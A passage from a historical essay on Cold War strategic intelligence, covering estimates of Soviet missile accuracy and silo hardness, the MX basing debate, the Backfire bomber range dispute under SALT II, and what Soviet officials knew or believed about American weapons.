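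American planners thought the silos were far harder than the Soviet documents indicate. NRDC's *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of the 2001 study, uses a 1989 NATO target handbook and reports that planners thought severely damaging the hardest silos would take 10,000 to 25,000 psi. For the basic SS-11 silo, the handbook implies about 5,000 psi, while the Soviet documents give 30. The two sides may have defined hardness differently. The American figure is the pressure that has an even chance of causing severe damage, and the Soviet one is probably the pressure the builders designed the silo to withstand. This difference could explain a modest gap, but hardly a factor of more than 150.

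An error in hardness matters less than an equal error in CEP, because lethal radius shrinks only with the cube root of hardness, but this error was very large. NRDC gives a single 335-kiloton warhead from the later Minuteman III, with a CEP of 183 metres, a 39 per cent chance of severely damaging an SS-17 silo rated at 12,000 psi. The formula gives about 84 per cent for a hardness of 1,500 psi, the highest figure in the Soviet documents.

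In 1978 the agencies estimated that about 650 of the Soviet Union's 1,400 silo-based missiles would survive an American first strike. Using Soviet figures for silo hardness, Podvig estimates that about 300 would have survived in 1979, and expects that the number fell later as the United States fielded more accurate missiles. The agencies overrated both the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the hardness of Soviet silos, so they underestimated how many American missiles would survive an attack and overestimated how many Soviet missiles would. For 1988 they projected that about 670 Soviet missiles would survive an American attack and 17 American missiles would survive a Soviet one.

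### Nitze's argument

Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense who had helped negotiate SALT I, made these comparisons politically influential. In two articles in 1976 and 1977, he argued that the United States should judge the balance by the throw-weight each side would have left after a first nuclear attack, which analysts called "residual potential". The National Intelligence Estimates used similar measures from about 1976 until 1981.

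Nitze was also a leading member of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials and academics who campaigned for higher military spending and against SALT II. They and other critics of the treaty argued roughly as follows. The Soviet Union could attack the Minuteman silos with about 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs, since that many SS-18s, with ten warheads each, could put two warheads on every American silo. The United States would lose the only weapons it had that could hit Soviet silos promptly and accurately. The president could still order submarines and bombers to destroy Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. A president facing that choice might do nothing.

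Soviet leaders could benefit without launching the attack. If both governments believed it would work, Moscow could take greater risks in a crisis and expect Washington to back down. SALT II largely preserved the Soviet advantage in throw-weight, so the critics thought the treaty would make the danger permanent. Members of the committee also read the Soviet missile programme as proof that Moscow wanted to be able to strike first and win.

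According to an account reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Henry Kissinger spoke of nuclear superiority as meaningless in 1974, but by 1979 he argued that American superiority had been valuable and that the coming Soviet superiority was a cause for concern.

Nitze accepted that the United States could still retaliate after losing its ICBMs. The disagreement was over whether a president would, and no estimate of missile accuracy could settle that. But Nitze's argument also assumed that Soviet leaders could expect an attack on the ICBMs to work, and that assumption depended on the accuracy figures.

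### The replies

Opponents pointed first to the weapons that would survive. According to the Congressional Budget Office, submarines carried about half of the American warheads, and bombers carried about half of the force's capacity to destroy large areas. In December 1980 the agencies themselves estimated that the American forces left after a Soviet attack could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's economic value. A president would also not have had to choose between attacking cities and doing nothing, because the remaining warheads could hit Soviet army bases or isolated factories.

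Americans would not have seen the attack as limited, either. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* reproduces an estimate by the Office of Technology Assessment that 2 million to 20 million people caught without adequate shelter would die from radioactive fallout. Nitze's argument depended on a president holding back after those deaths to save the remaining cities.

Other replies concerned the attack itself. Two warheads aimed at one silo can interfere with each other, which analysts called "fratricide". If they arrive together, radiation from the first explosion destroys the second warhead. If the second arrives a few seconds later, it meets a fireball, violent winds and thousands of tons of debris. At six kilometres a second, a collision with a particle of a few grams would probably destroy the warhead. The larger particles take up to 20 minutes to fall, but if the attacker waits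 that long, the Minutemen that survived the first wave can launch, and they rise slowly enough to pass through the dust without much harm. The attacker could try to keep them in their silos by exploding more warheads over the field at intervals, a tactic called "pindown", but this would use up weapons.

Bunn and Tsipis estimated how much such problems would weaken an attack. They started with two 550-kiloton warheads, each with a CEP of about 250 metres, aimed at each 2,000 psi silo.

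| Assumption | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Every weapon works | 86% |
| 75 per cent of weapons work | 72% |
| The same, with mild fratricide | 65% |
| The same, with accuracy, reliability, yield and silo hardness all somewhat worse than the attacker expected | 45% |

Bunn and Tsipis also considered shared errors, such as a mistake in the map of a missile field. Unlike random errors, these do not average out over 2,000 warheads, and an attacker cannot measure them by firing test missiles at Kamchatka. Shared errors of under 100 metres make little difference, but they thought larger ones were possible. No country had ever launched hundreds of missiles in a coordinated attack, so nobody knew how the crews or the weapons would perform.

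They allowed for an error of only 10 per cent in CEP and called even that conservative, but the Soviet documents put the CEP nearly 50 per cent above the figure they had used. Substituting the Soviet CEP alone lowers their result from 72 per cent to 47 per cent, almost as large a drop as all their other allowances produce together.

### The Scowcroft Commission and the MX

The United States was by then developing a new ICBM, the MX, with ten accurate warheads. According to a Senate hearing on the 1981 budget, the president had ordered full-scale development because the existing missiles were vulnerable, and the MX's basing system might cost as much as $20 billion. Under the Carter administration's plan, the Air Force would have moved the missiles among many shelters so that Soviet planners would not know which to attack. The Reagan administration proposed instead to pack 100 new silos close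 together, so that fratricide would protect them. Congress was not persuaded, and in January 1983 Reagan asked a commission under the retired general Brent Scowcroft to find a solution.

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) did not question the accuracy estimates and accepted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American ICBM silos. But it argued that this mattered less than people thought, because a Soviet attack would also have to deal with the American bombers.

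The commission argued that the bombers and ICBMs were safer together than either would have been alone, because Soviet missiles would take different times to reach them. Soviet submarines near the American coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos. Soviet ICBMs could destroy silos but took about half an hour to arrive. If Soviet commanders timed all the warheads to land together, they would have to launch the ICBMs first, and the alert bombers would take off as soon as American sensors detected the launch. If they launched everything together, warheads would explode on the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before any reached a silo, and the president could launch the Minutemen in that time.

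The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, developing a small single-warhead missile that would be a less tempting target, and seeking arms control agreements that counted warheads instead of launchers. It estimated the five-year cost of 100 MX missiles in the old silos at $14.6 billion, compared with $22.9 billion for closely spaced silos. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Reagan endorsed the recommendations on 19 April, and ten days later Senators William Cohen, Sam Nunn and Charles Percy wrote in support, while pressing him to change the American position in the arms talks.

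The MX was therefore to go into the same vulnerable silos it had been designed to avoid. The commission instead argued that the Soviet Union could destroy hardened targets quickly and the United States could not, and that cancelling the missile after spending $5 billion would weaken the American negotiating position. The New Leader's *The Politics of Saving the MX* called the report a clever political package and a recipe for acquiring the missile. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that 200 Soviet warheads, half of them very large, could destroy 77 of the 100 missiles and the 770 warheads on them. The Congressional Budget Office had warned in 1978 that MX missiles in silos would give Moscow a strong reason to strike first in a crisis.

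The commission answered that 100 missiles could not threaten all the Soviet silos. That held on the American hardness ratings, but the silos were softer than American planners believed. NRDC gives one MX warhead a 73 per cent chance of severely damaging a silo of the hardest type on those ratings, so planners would have wanted two warheads for each. Against a silo of the real hardness, 1,500 psi, the same formula shows that one working warhead would almost certainly have succeeded. At 85 per cent reliability, the thousand warheads on 100 missiles could therefore have destroyed about 850 silos, more than the roughly 820 hardened silos the Soviet Union had. Congress eventually paid to deploy 50 missiles, which the Air Force put into Minuteman silos in Wyoming from 1986.

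### Judging without the documents

Podvig used Soviet papers that no American analyst could have read in 1981, and someone defending the estimates can fairly say that planners had to decide without them. Bunn and Tsipis thought the threat was exaggerated, but they agreed that planners who are unsure of the other side's accuracy must make assumptions that are cautious for the defender. Underestimating Soviet accuracy was the more dangerous mistake. If the Air Force had planned for a CEP of 370 metres and the true figure had been 220, about 100 Minutemen would have survived an attack instead of the expected 390. A new missile takes years to build, so the government could not wait for certainty.

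This is a good reason to prepare for a CEP of 220 metres, but not to present the result as the likely outcome. Soule had published results for several accuracies in 1978, each with a range of uncertainty. In 1983 Bunn and Tsipis wrote that one could realistically say only that an attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 per cent of the silos. The Soviet figures are near the bottom of that range. An official estimate that gave the whole range would have been much less alarming, and the evidence for it was available at the time.

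A cautious Soviet general deciding whether to attack would have to consider how badly the plan might go. The same uncertainty that made American planners expect 90 per cent destruction should have made the general fear achieving only 45 per cent.

The cautious assumption about the hardness of Soviet silos depended on the question being asked. For an American officer choosing how many warheads to aim at a silo, it was cautious to assume that the silo was very hard. But an official asking whether the MX might frighten Moscow into striking first should have worried that the silos were soft.

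## How bomber range was estimated, and the Backfire dispute

The first large American misjudgment of Soviet strategic forces concerned bombers. At an air display in Moscow in July 1955, American observers counted far more of the new Bison heavy bombers than they had expected. By most later accounts, the pilots had circled back and flown past a second time. American intelligence agencies then forecast several hundred Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960, and fear of a "bomber gap" helped the US Air Force win money for more bombers. According to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, the CIA needed several years and photographs of Soviet airfields from U-2 spy planes to prove that the numbers were too high. When the two governments exchanged figures for SALT II in 1979, the Soviet Union listed only 156 heavy bombers.

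Analysts could determine the number of bombers from photographs, but not their range. In the 1970s the agencies argued for years over the range of the Tu-22M, which the West called Backfire. If it could attack the United States, American negotiators had a case for counting every one against the SALT II ceiling.

### From photographs to fuel to range

For bombers, analysts had little of the kind of telemetry they used to estimate the weight of missiles. Soviet crews tested the Backfire at Ramenskoye, near Moscow, and at Akhtubinsk, near the Volga. The American ground posts were roughly 1,000 kilometres away or more, and an aircraft 15 kilometres up drops below the horizon at about 440 kilometres. The Space Review found some indication that the United States intercepted telemetry from the test flights, perhaps by satellite. Even a complete recording would have shown only that day's flight,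 which might not have been the longest the aircraft could make.

Analysts therefore started from pictures. By the mid-1970s the best American satellites could distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres across. Analysts measured the Backfire's fuselage and checked the result against aircraft of known size on the same airfield, such as the Tu-95 Bear. They estimated how much of the space inside could hold fuel, then made assumptions about the engines and the way the crew would fly. For steady cruising flight, the standard formula is

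$$\text{range} = \frac{V}{c} \times \frac{L}{D} \times \ln\frac{W_{\text{start}}}{W_{\text{end}}}$$

where $V$ is the speed, $c$ the weight of fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust, $L/D$ the ratio of lift to drag, and the last term depends on how much of the starting weight is fuel. A photograph shows the shape, which gives some idea of the drag. It does not show how thirsty the engines are or where the tanks end.

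Western reference books gave the Backfire an empty weight of 114,790 pounds, 150,110 pounds of fuel, a maximum payload of 22,075 pounds and a maximum take-off weight of 270,000 pounds. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a case study that Air Force colonel Stephen Croker wrote at a State Department seminar in 1979–80, reproduces these figures. With full tanks and a full payload, the aircraft would have weighed nearly 17,000 pounds more than its maximum take-off weight. A crew carrying the full payload would have had to leave that much fuel behind, which by the formula would have cut the range by about 16 per cent.

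The fuel figure of about 68 tonnes was too high. In 1977 Bill Sweetman, a writer at the British magazine *Flight International*, and a colleague made a separate estimate from one grainy photograph of a Backfire in flight, which they traced into a scale plan and side view. They concluded that the thin outer wings could not hold much fuel. They also concluded that the tanks could not run forward as far as the cockpit, because nearly all the fuel would then have been ahead of the centre of gravity and the aircraft would have gone out of balance as the fuel burned. Their estimate was 50 tonnes. In 1992 Sweetman found the true figure, 54 tonnes, in a fact sheet from Tupolev, the aircraft's designers.

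Replacing 68 tonnes of fuel with 54 in the formula cuts the range by 15 per cent if the rest of the aircraft weighed as much as the books listed. If the listed take-off weight was right and the structure was heavier, the cut is 28 per cent.

### The rival estimates

American satellites first photographed the Backfire in 1969, at the Kazan aircraft factory, and arguments about its range began in 1971. For a few years most organisations' estimates were long and fairly similar, including those from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, the aircraft companies North American Rockwell and General Dynamics, and Britain's Royal Air Force. Then the CIA reworked the problem with help from the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas and estimated a much shorter range.

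Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, demanded to know why only the CIA's figure was so low. The CIA office in charge replied that the four earlier studies all assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines performed like an improved version of those on the Soviet supersonic airliner, and that the aircraft took off and cruised with ideal aerodynamics. Nobody had validated these assumptions, and the CIA had new evidence against them. Because the four studies shared the assumptions, their agreement was hardly better evidence than a single study would have been.

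In the National Intelligence Estimate of December 1976, the CIA and the State Department judged the Backfire's capabilities against the United States without refuelling to be "marginal", while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Air Force called them significant. The table gives the figures for unrefuelled, one-way range.

| Estimate | Nautical miles | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Early analysis, as reported by Croker | 4,775 to 5,200 | 8,800 to 9,600 |
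| Air Force, 1976 | 5,400 | 10,000 |
| CIA and State Department, 1976 | 3,525 to 4,150 | 6,500 to 7,700 |
| Range known after the Cold War | 3,700 | 6,800 |

The Air Force's estimate was 46 per cent too high. The CIA's range of estimates included the true value, towards the lower end. If the Air Force assumed a fuel load like the one in the reference books, that mistake alone would explain between half and nearly all of its error.

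Keegan also argued that the second model, the Backfire B, ought to fly farther because it had a larger wing and had lost the bulky pods under the first model's wings. The CIA cited an unpublished NASA study that found the larger wing also had more drag. Keegan pointed out that every Backfire seen so far carried a probe for refuelling in flight. The CIA's analysts knew this, but the Soviet Union had few tankers and was not building more. A naval officer on the intelligence staff wrote in August 1976 that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

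Each side accused the other of slanting the evidence. In September 1976 *Aviation Week* reported that the CIA's study had been manipulated, a charge aimed at Secretary of State Kissinger, who wanted a SALT agreement. *Letter to the Honorable Howard H. Baker, Jr. from George Bush* (Bush, 1976) enclosed the story and the replies to it. Bush, then the CIA's director, had told the editor that the agency's analysts would resign before manipulating a study. The timing partly supports Bush. According to a CIA chronology, other agencies had known of the new analysis since April 1975, and in March 1977 the official American position in the talks was still that the Backfire should count as a heavy bomber.

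An engineer at McDonnell Douglas made the opposite accusation, telling Sweetman that Keegan had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract to make its team raise its numbers, and that the company's head refused. This is a single account, recalled years later. The intelligence scholar Robert Clark wrote that rival McDonnell Douglas teams worked for the CIA and the Air Force. The Space Review found no evidence of an Air Force team, but Croker records that the Defense Intelligence Agency commissioned a study from the company's California branch, which may be the origin of the story.

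### Where the line fell

By every estimate, a Backfire could not bomb New York and fly home without refuelling. Murmansk, near the Backfire bases on the Kola peninsula, is about 6,500 kilometres from New York, 6,700 from Washington and 8,600 from Havana, measured on the map. With the range the CIA estimated, a Backfire could just about reach the East Coast but would then have nowhere to land. With the Air Force's estimate, it could bomb the East Coast and land in Cuba. The contractors' studies, as Croker summarises them, pointed to a marginal capability to fly one way at high altitude over the United States and land in a third country.

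All of these figures assume that the crew cruised high and below the speed of sound, with the wings spread. The Backfire's swing wings and slender shape suggested that it was meant for a supersonic dash or a low approach through heavy defences, both of which burn far more fuel per kilometre. According to the 1976 estimate, however, in-flight refuelling would considerably increase the aircraft's intercontinental capability, even on the lowest range figures. The Americans were reluctant to bring refuelling into the talks because their own bombers depended on it and Washington wanted its tankers left out of SALT.

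On 21 January 1976, Brezhnev tried to end the argument by giving Kissinger an official figure for the Backfire. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Brezhnev gave a maximum range of 2,200 kilometres, and that the interpreter corrected this to a radius, the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return. Kissinger asked at what speed and altitude, and Brezhnev did not know. General Mikhail Kozlov of the Soviet General Staff explained that the aircraft had flown at 18,000 metres, partly above the speed of sound, with a minimal load, and that a maximum load would reduce the radius to 1,000 kilometres. Pressed about an entirely subsonic flight, Kozlov conceded a radius of 2,400 kilometres with a tailwind, and agreed that this meant a one-way range of 4,500 to 5,000 kilometres. Kissinger told Brezhnev that American generals doubled the Backfire's range and Soviet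 generals cut it in half.

The real range of 6,800 kilometres was well above Kozlov's figure. The declared radius was not necessarily false, because a crew on a combat mission keeps fuel in reserve and may dash at supersonic speed, which makes the practical radius much less than half the maximum range. But it did not answer Kissinger's question about a subsonic flight at high altitude. Kissinger reported to Washington in *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant* that when he asked again that evening, Kozlov only repeated the "maximum operational" radius.

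Even by the Soviet figures, the Backfire could reach part of the United States. Croker reports that Backfires flew reconnaissance missions from Anadyr, a base in the Soviet far north-east about 1,700 kilometres from Anchorage. Seattle is about 4,000 kilometres from Anadyr, within the one-way range that Kozlov accepted. The Backfire's ability to attack the United States therefore depended as much on where it was based as on its fuel.

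### The Soviet statement

The Soviet leadership refused to count the Backfire. The Soviet Union already had to dismantle 200 to 250 missile launchers and bombers to meet the SALT II ceiling, and it would have had to give up one more for every Backfire counted. Brezhnev had also personally assured two American presidents that the Backfire was not a strategic weapon. Counting it would have let Moscow reopen the question of American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, which Washington was determined to keep out of the treaty. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, thought American cruise missiles mattered far more than the Backfire.

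In January 1976 Kissinger proposed a separate limit of 275 Backfires until the end of 1982, in return for a limit on American ships armed with cruise missiles. Brezhnev did not accept. The Carter administration then sought written assurances, and at various points asked for a ban on Arctic or forward bases and limits on training. It had dropped most of these requests by the time Carter and Brezhnev met in Vienna.

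On 16 June 1979 Brezhnev handed Carter a short statement describing the Backfire as a medium bomber that the Soviet side did not intend to make capable of operating at intercontinental distances. The Soviet side stated that it would not increase the bomber's radius of action enough for it to strike American territory, or give it that capability in any other way, including in-flight refuelling. It also stated that it would not raise the production rate above "the present rate".

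The statement did not specify the rate. Carter asked for confirmation that it was 30 a year, and Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, refused to answer. The next day, after Carter pounded the table, Brezhnev confirmed the number aloud and called it "another Soviet concession". Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty, and he reserved the right to build a comparable American bomber. The Backfire was not counted in the treaty's totals.

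### What the promises were worth

Critics of the treaty found the Soviet assurances on the Backfire easy to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted the bomber counted because of its capability, regardless of how Moscow intended to use it. In a draft report, the Senate Armed Services Committee's majority objected that Brezhnev had promised not to give the aircraft a capability it already had, and called his statement false. The Soviets had not signed the statement. A House panel estimated that 400 Backfires would add 25 to 30 per cent to the explosive power Soviet forces could deliver, and argued that assurances that held in peacetime were irrelevant in a war.

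The promise about range was the hardest to check, because detecting an increase required an agreed starting figure. The American agencies' estimates of the existing aircraft's range differed by more than 1,000 nautical miles, and the CIA's own highest estimate was 18 per cent above its lowest. Soviet engineers could have increased the Backfire's range by a tenth without taking it outside the CIA's estimates. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, doubted that the United States could verify a ban on such upgrades. When the White House announced that it would treat any significant upgrade as inconsistent with the statement, the Soviet government answered that American interpretations did not bind it.

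Refuelling was easier to watch. Satellites could photograph tankers, and Vance told senators that the United States would notice if the Soviet Union began pairing them with Backfires. American analysts could also see that about half the aircraft were going to the navy, for attacking ships, and half to bomber units suited to targets around the Soviet periphery. This was evidence about plans, which can change in a crisis. But a force that has never practised refuelling on long flights cannot quickly learn to do it well, so the promise had some value even in the case that worried the House panel.

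Brezhnev had suggested another reason to believe a declaration, telling Kissinger in 1976 that if the official figure proved untrue, "I would stand exposed before the whole world." The risk of exposure makes a declaration more believable only if the other side can eventually find out the truth. In this case it did not find out until after the Cold War, when exposure could no longer harm Brezhnev.

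The production rate was the only part of the statement that outsiders could count. By 1983 some American officials suspected that the factory was building more than 30 a year, and the government's photo-interpretation centre re-examined the satellite pictures. The study, the CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983), used only pictures taken between 15 June and 15 July of each year, when the weather gave the best coverage. The interpreters counted the Backfires at 13 sites, comprising the factory, the test centres and the airfields, and took the increase in the total since the previous summer as the year's production.

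They found 30, 31, 31 and 30 new aircraft in the four years after the summit, a total of 122, which was two more than the limit allowed. The centre was confident that no year's total had exceeded 31. Senator Carl Levin had wondered in advance whether 31 or 32 aircraft in a year would justify abandoning the treaty. An excess of one is about the smallest that could be detected by comparing two summer snapshots.

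The same table supports a better argument for the critics than overproduction. In the year before Brezhnev promised not to exceed "the present rate", the factory built only 22 Backfires, down from 31 the previous year. The centre attributed the drop to retooling for a new model. Production averaged between 26 and 27 a year over those two years, so a limit of 30 allowed slightly more than before. The limit did rule out the largest forecasts. In 1976 Team B had predicted 500 Backfires by 1984, but the photo-interpreters had counted only 253 by July 1983. Production ended in 1993 at just under 500.

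START later defined a heavy bomber partly as one with a range of more than 8,000 kilometres, a threshold between the CIA's and the Air Force's estimates for the Backfire. In 1991 Moscow again dealt with the aircraft in a separate declaration, this time with a limit on the number in service (300, plus 200 for the navy) that satellites could check.

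## What the Soviet Union knew about American weapons

A Soviet analyst could read the Pentagon's budget to learn how many missiles the United States planned to buy, while American photo-interpreters had to count Backfires on Soviet airfields to learn how many the factory built in a year. Soule's 1978 paper for the Congressional Budget Office showed Soviet readers how much blast Americans thought their own silos could withstand and how accurate they thought Soviet missiles were. Senators discussed the cost and basing of the MX in a published hearing while the missile was still in development, and *Aviation Week* printed much of what officials told its reporters.

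The best evidence of what Soviet officials made of American weapons comes from the interviews in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995). The interviewees were more than 20 former officers, weapons designers and party officials, and most of the interviews were recorded in Moscow from 1990 onwards. Hines, a former US Army officer, had spent about nine years among the American analysts who studied Soviet strategy. One interviewee, a missile specialist from the party's defence industry department, said that Dmitrii Ustinov, who oversaw the arms industry before becoming defence minister in 1976, scrupulously followed American technical developments until his death.

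### Trawlers off the test ranges

The United States tested missiles over the Atlantic from Cape Canaveral and over the Pacific from California, so Soviet ships could wait close to the launch sites without entering American waters. *U.S. Missile Tests* (1960), an item in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, reported that the *Vega*, a Soviet trawler about 150 feet long, had appeared at an American missile testing site and later off Norfolk, Virginia, the home base of most of the Atlantic Fleet. The testing site was in international waters, so the ship had a right to be there.

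Soviet yards began building intelligence ships based on trawler designs in the late 1950s. Trawlers suited the work because their insulated refrigeration compartments had room for electronics and their hulls were steady in heavy seas, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Russian Spy Ship off Delaware Brings Back Cold War Memories* (2017). In the 1960s, the intelligence ships were a common sight off submarine bases and Cape Canaveral.

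By the same formula that limited the listening posts in Iran, a ship 22 kilometres off the Florida coast would have had a clear line to a missile only about 40 metres above the pad. The post at Kabkan had to wait until a missile was tens of kilometres up. A converted fishing boat off Florida could therefore have picked up readings from the first stage, which American collectors hardly ever got from Tyuratam. How much the crews recorded is hard to establish, because Hines found the Soviet archives for the years after 1963 virtually closed.

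The Americans could hide a test from an intelligence ship by waiting until it left. According to Asia Times, long after the Cold War the United States delayed a missile test off Hawaii to keep a Russian intelligence ship, the *Kareliya*, from gathering data on it.

### Telephone calls, satellites and agents

Soviet listeners also targeted American communications. *Soviet Signals Intelligence (SIGINT)* (Ball, 1989) describes the Soviet interception service as the largest in the world, with a major station at Lourdes in Cuba and satellite dishes at more than a dozen diplomatic buildings abroad. The signal from an American domestic communications satellite covers the whole continental United States and the neighbouring land and sea, so a listener can receive it from outside the country. Listeners can also use smaller dishes than the official ones: Ball cites a study which found that, with better-cooled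 amplifiers, a 12-metre dish could replace the standard 30-metre dish for one international satellite system, and a 5-metre dish was enough for some of its signals.

Around the end of 1977, a White House group under President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, met to discuss how to protect American communications. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Subcommittee Meeting* record its conclusion that government agencies and their contractors should protect even unclassified messages if they would be useful to an adversary. By then 11 telecommunications carriers and 17 defence contractors had received a secret briefing on the problem. The group agreed that this secrecy was stifling honest discussion with the companies. It did not decide who would pay for protection.

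Spies could supply secrets that American officials did not discuss by telephone. Christopher Boyce was a clerk at TRW, the company that built the Rhyolite satellite. From 1975 he took secret documents about satellites, and a friend sold them to the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. By the end of January 1977, when both men were in custody, the Soviet government had probably learned that an American satellite could intercept signals from its missile tests.

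### Figures that had to be inferred

The Soviet count of American launchers was exact. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who tested missiles and nuclear weapons for more than 25 years, told Hines's colleagues that the United States had 1,710 in 1975, the total of 1,000 Minuteman silos, 54 Titan silos and 656 missile tubes on submarines.

Accuracy was harder to judge because the official figures were secret. Kalashnikov listed what he called the "radius" for successive American missiles. He did not say whether this meant the CEP or the "maximum error" that Soviet engineers normally used, which is about 2.3 times as large. The last column of the table assumes he meant maximum error.

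| Year | Missile | Kalashnikov's radius | Equivalent CEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | First Minuteman | 4 km | 1,700 m |
| 1965 | Minuteman II | 2.1 km | 910 m |
| 1970 | Minuteman III | 1.2 km | 520 m |
| 1975 | Improved Minuteman III | 0.8 km | 350 m |
| 1980 | Minuteman III | 0.5 km | 220 m |
| 1985 | MX | 0.25 km | 110 m |
| 1990 | MX | 0.15 km | 65 m |

The assumption fits the Natural Resources Defense Council's figure for the later Minuteman III, a CEP of 183 metres. The converted Soviet figure for 1980 is only about a fifth larger, but if the 500 metres were itself a CEP, the Soviet estimate would have been nearly three times as large. Kalashnikov was speaking in 1993 and may have used information published after the years he described, so the list is weak evidence of what Soviet analysts believed at the time.

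On other questions Soviet officials tended to assume the worst, as American officials did. Vitalii Kataev, whose papers contained the Soviet accuracy figures, said that intelligence assessments of the United States always reached the leadership "skewed in favor of the maximal threat", on the principle that overestimating was safer. In 1984 the General Staff assumed that the United States could have 500,000 troops ready to fight in the Persian Gulf within a month. It asked Vitalii Tsygichko, a military modeller, to check, and he calculated that this would take at least four and a half months, mainly because of limited transport inside the United States and too few ships and aircraft. The actual deployment in 1990 and 1991 took more than five months.

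Soviet officials made such errors even about the Space Shuttle, which the United States developed in public. They took it for a military system and built a copy, the Buran, over the objections of their own defence ministry. Kataev insisted that the MX programme had begun by 1963, citing intelligence reports that American researchers were using the letters "MX". When Hines objected that it dated from the 1970s, Kataev told him he was wrong. Kataev seems to have been using the name for the whole American effort to improve accuracy, which was real, but this put the ten-warhead missile a decade before anyone had designed it.

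### Expecting a first strike

Nearly all the Soviet officials told Hines that they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Their evidence included accurate MIRVed missiles, NATO's refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and the Minuteman silos. According to the summary of the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), Soviet satellite photographs showed that the silos had rather poor overhead cover and were grouped close to one another and to their control centres. A government needs to protect its silos if it expects to be attacked first, but not if it plans to fire first, because the silos will then be empty when the enemy's warheads arrive.

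General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, made the same inference in an interview printed in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the version of the research that a contractor prepared for the Pentagon. He said that Soviet silos could withstand more than 1,400 psi and that American ones were weaker. His claim may have been nearly true of the Soviet silos still in use in 1992, but it was not true earlier. According to the figures in Kataev's papers, fewer than a third of Soviet silos were that hard even in 1985, and Soule had assumed a higher figure for Minuteman. Kataev told Hines that in the late 1960s American silos withstood 284 psi and Soviet ones 28.

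The close grouping was a smaller weakness than it looked. Minuteman silos stood at least 5 kilometres apart, too far for a single warhead to destroy two. Scaling up the lethal radius of a half-megaton warhead shows that even a 20-megaton weapon would have destroyed a 284 psi silo only within about 2 kilometres. The control centres were more exposed, because each ran ten silos and an attacker could try to disable all ten by destroying one target. To guard against this, the United States had aircraft that could launch the missiles if the centres were destroyed. Korobushin listed these flying command posts among the signs that an American attack was coming, although they would have been most useful after a Soviet attack.

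Soviet officials may have inferred from weak American silos that the United States believed in striking first because they had seen one of their own ministers neglect protection for that reason. According to General Igor Illarionov, an aide to Ustinov, Defence Minister Andrei Grechko blocked any hardening of Soviet silos beyond 28 psi and cancelled a mobile missile in 1968 because he believed in striking first. But the United States had another reason to accept some risk to its silos, since it relied so heavily on submarines.

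American signals meant to discourage an attack could also have the opposite effect. Officials in the Carter administration leaked the essence of Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 order on nuclear targeting, to let Soviet leaders know that American missiles threatened the things they valued most. The interviewees read it as a plan for a surprise attack on the leadership. They feared the Pershing II missile, which arrived in West Germany in 1983, for the same reason. Kataev said its only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. The Americans gave its range as about 1,800 kilometres, but Moscow is about 2,000 kilometres from the bases in southern Germany. The Soviet view therefore depended on disbelieving the published range, much as the US Air Force had disbelieved Soviet figures for the Backfire.

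They were partly right. Burr and Savranskaya point out that American war plans from the early 1960s included an option to attack first if intelligence gave unequivocal warning of a coming Soviet strike. Viktor Surikov, a senior missile researcher, told Hines that the Soviet posture was basically the same. Being ready to strike first on warning is different from planning to start a war, but the interviewees applied that distinction more readily to their own side than to the Americans.

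The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. The men were recalling events 10 to 30 years old, and fear of attack was a respectable way to explain a huge arms programme. At least one of them disagreed with the rest. Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the missile industry's main research institute for 30 years, said that by the late 1960s the Soviet Union had enough ICBMs not to expect an American attack. In the early 1980s, though, the fear was strong enough that the party's defence department organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. Kataev said the department regarded those years as a pre-war period.

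### The American plan to encrypt

American officials had their own reasons to keep telemetry secret, and they acted on them before the dispute over Soviet encryption began. In July 1972 David Brandwein, whose articles explained how to read Soviet telemetry, learned that the Air Force's missile development organisation planned to encrypt the telemetry on all American missile tests by 1974. He asked for confirmation and for the directive behind the plan. The reply cited a May 1971 regulation that required encryption of any telemetry that became classified once processed.

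On 28 July Brandwein passed the messages to Carl Duckett, who headed the CIA's science and technology directorate. *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein* (1972) records that he was "really worried" and wanted the Air Force to change its plans. He was concerned that they might breach the ban on deliberate concealment in the ABM Treaty, signed two months earlier. He suggested approaching John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, who had initiated the order; raising the matter at the Verification Panel, the White House group on arms control; or asking Howard Stoertz to take it up with the officials who monitored SALT. Foster, a physicist, challenged Stoertz over Soviet missile accuracy in 1975.

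An Air Force lawyer could have defended the plan, because the ABM Treaty bans only concealment that impedes checks on that treaty, and telemetry from a Minuteman reveals little about missile defences. The Interim Agreement contained the same ban, but satellites could count the launchers it limited without telemetry. Brandwein's argument was stronger as policy than as law. If the United States encrypted telemetry from its own tests, it could hardly object when the Soviet Union did the same, and his office depended on Soviet telemetry.

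The released file contains no answer from Duckett or Foster, and it does not show whether the Air Force abandoned, delayed or partly carried out the plan.

### Why secrecy was worth more to Moscow

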